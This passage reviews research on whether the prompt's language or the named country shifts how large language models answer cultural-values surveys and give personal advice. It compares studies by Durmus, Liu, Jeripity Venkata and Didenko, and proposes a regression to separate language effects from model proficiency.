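Durmus and colleagues got a different result in 2023. According to Liu and colleagues, translating the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not bring the model closer to speakers of those languages. Durmus and colleagues tested a single model through its first-token probabilities, which are usually too concentrated to show a small change in opinion, whereas a written percentage can move by a few points. The model was also older and may have known the three languages less well, but testing one model can't show whether translation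 would have brought a more proficient one closer. The two studies differ in the model, the method and the translations, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

### Language compared with naming the country

*LLMs and Cultural Values*, from November 2025, separates the effect of prompt language from the effect of naming a country. It used 39 items from the World Values Survey and 24 from a survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. It prompted models to answer from a general human perspective in each of 11 languages, or from the perspective of a person from a given country, in either English or that country's language.

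Changing only the prompt language changed the answers about as much as changing only the named country. The study measured variation with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the countries' average answers divided by their mean. On the World Values Survey items, this coefficient averaged 0.16 when only the language changed, 0.18 when only the named country changed, and 0.20 when both did, compared with 0.21 for people.

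However, the changes often went in the wrong direction. Hofstede's survey places countries on six dimensions, such as individualism. When only the prompt language changed, the correlation between models' and people's scores across countries averaged 0.10. It was 0.36 for individualism and close to zero for three of the others. When the prompt also named the country, the average rose to 0.28. Over the whole study, naming the country improved alignment more than changing the language, and doing both was no better than naming the country in an English prompt.

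People in different countries disagree strongly about abortion, with a coefficient of variation of 0.45, but changing the prompt language produced a coefficient of only 0.07 in the models' answers. On the importance of knowing about science in daily life, the coefficient was 0.22 for people and 0.42 for models prompted in different languages. Naming the country in an English prompt produced a coefficient of 0.17 on the same question. Because the models' answers to the science question varied much more with language than with country, the wording of the translation or confusion about the ten-point scale is a likelier cause of the variation than values.

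The study reports valid replies and consistency in each language, but not proficiency. Capability alone also poorly explains the differences between models. When only the language changed, the average correlation was 0.29 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04 for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that the local language usually helped even when the prompt already named the country. But Liu and colleagues measured the level of alignment, which can rise because a model's percentages become more realistic in general, while the correlation across countries used here rises only if the model gets the differences between countries right. The benefit Liu and colleagues found also varied by country for the strongest model, GPT-5. Once the prompt named the country, switching to the local language raised GPT-5's alignment by 0.024 for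 Japan and 0.021 for Vietnam, but only 0.003 for China and almost nothing for Germany.

### Shifts in opposite directions

The clearest evidence against a pure proficiency explanation comes from advice on personal dilemmas. In the April 2026 audit by Jeripity Venkata, three models gave advice on ten situations, such as an arranged marriage or a disagreement with a manager. Two judges rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The table compares prompts in the user's language with English prompts, where both named the user's country.

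| Model | Change in individualism in the user's language | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.144 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.094 | 0.097 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.139 | 0.034 |

Proficiency was not measured here either, but all three models gave advice that averaged around 4, so weak comprehension should pull their ratings down towards the neutral 3. Claude's ratings did fall, but Gemini's rose. Gemini's ratings could still have risen because of the Google Translate translations, or because the judges rated the same advice differently in different languages. But all three models had the same translations and judges, so a bias that raised or lowered every rating equally could explain one of the shifts, but not the difference of 0.28 between Claude and Gemini.

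The statistical evidence is modest. A strict correction for three tests would require a p-value below 0.0167, which Claude's result narrowly misses and Gemini's clearly misses. Jeripity Venkata describes GPT-5.4 as responding to the stated country regardless of language, but GPT-5.4's estimated shift is about two-thirds of Gemini's, and the test may have been too weak to confirm it. The shifts are also small compared with the models' overall lean, since their advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries would predict.

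### Stable rankings and a test at equal proficiency

The stable model ranking that Didenko and colleagues reported in September 2026 also held between English and Russian, the two languages in which they tested eleven of the models. They measured its stability with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. With only two rankings, it is a rescaled rank correlation:

W = (1 + rank correlation) / 2

Two unrelated rankings therefore have an expected W of 0.5, not zero, so the researchers compared their results with randomly shuffled rankings.

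A stable ranking means that prompt language has little effect on which of two models is more secular, but it can still have a large effect on their answers. If every model became 10 points more traditional in Russian, the ranking would be identical and W would be 1. W also doesn't adjust for proficiency. If the scores of models less proficient in Russian all moved towards the middle, the ranking could change for that reason alone.

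To isolate the effect of language, researchers could measure how far each model's alignment gap moves when the prompt changes from English to another language, then relate that shift to the model's relative proficiency:

shift in gap = a + b × (relative proficiency − 1) + error

The intercept a is the effect of language when the model is equally proficient in both languages, and b measures how the shift changes as proficiency falls. If a is close to zero, the apparent effect of language comes from proficiency. The intercept would still include the effect of any translation errors, which may also have contributed to models' greater support for restricting human rights when prompted in Chinese and Hindi. Native speakers would need to check the questions, and the analysis should account for repeated measurements of the same models and languages.

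Much of the material for this test already exists, because Liu and colleagues have released their data and code for eight models and eight languages other than English. Other researchers could score the models' existing answers against every country and test the same models on a parallel benchmark such as Belebele.
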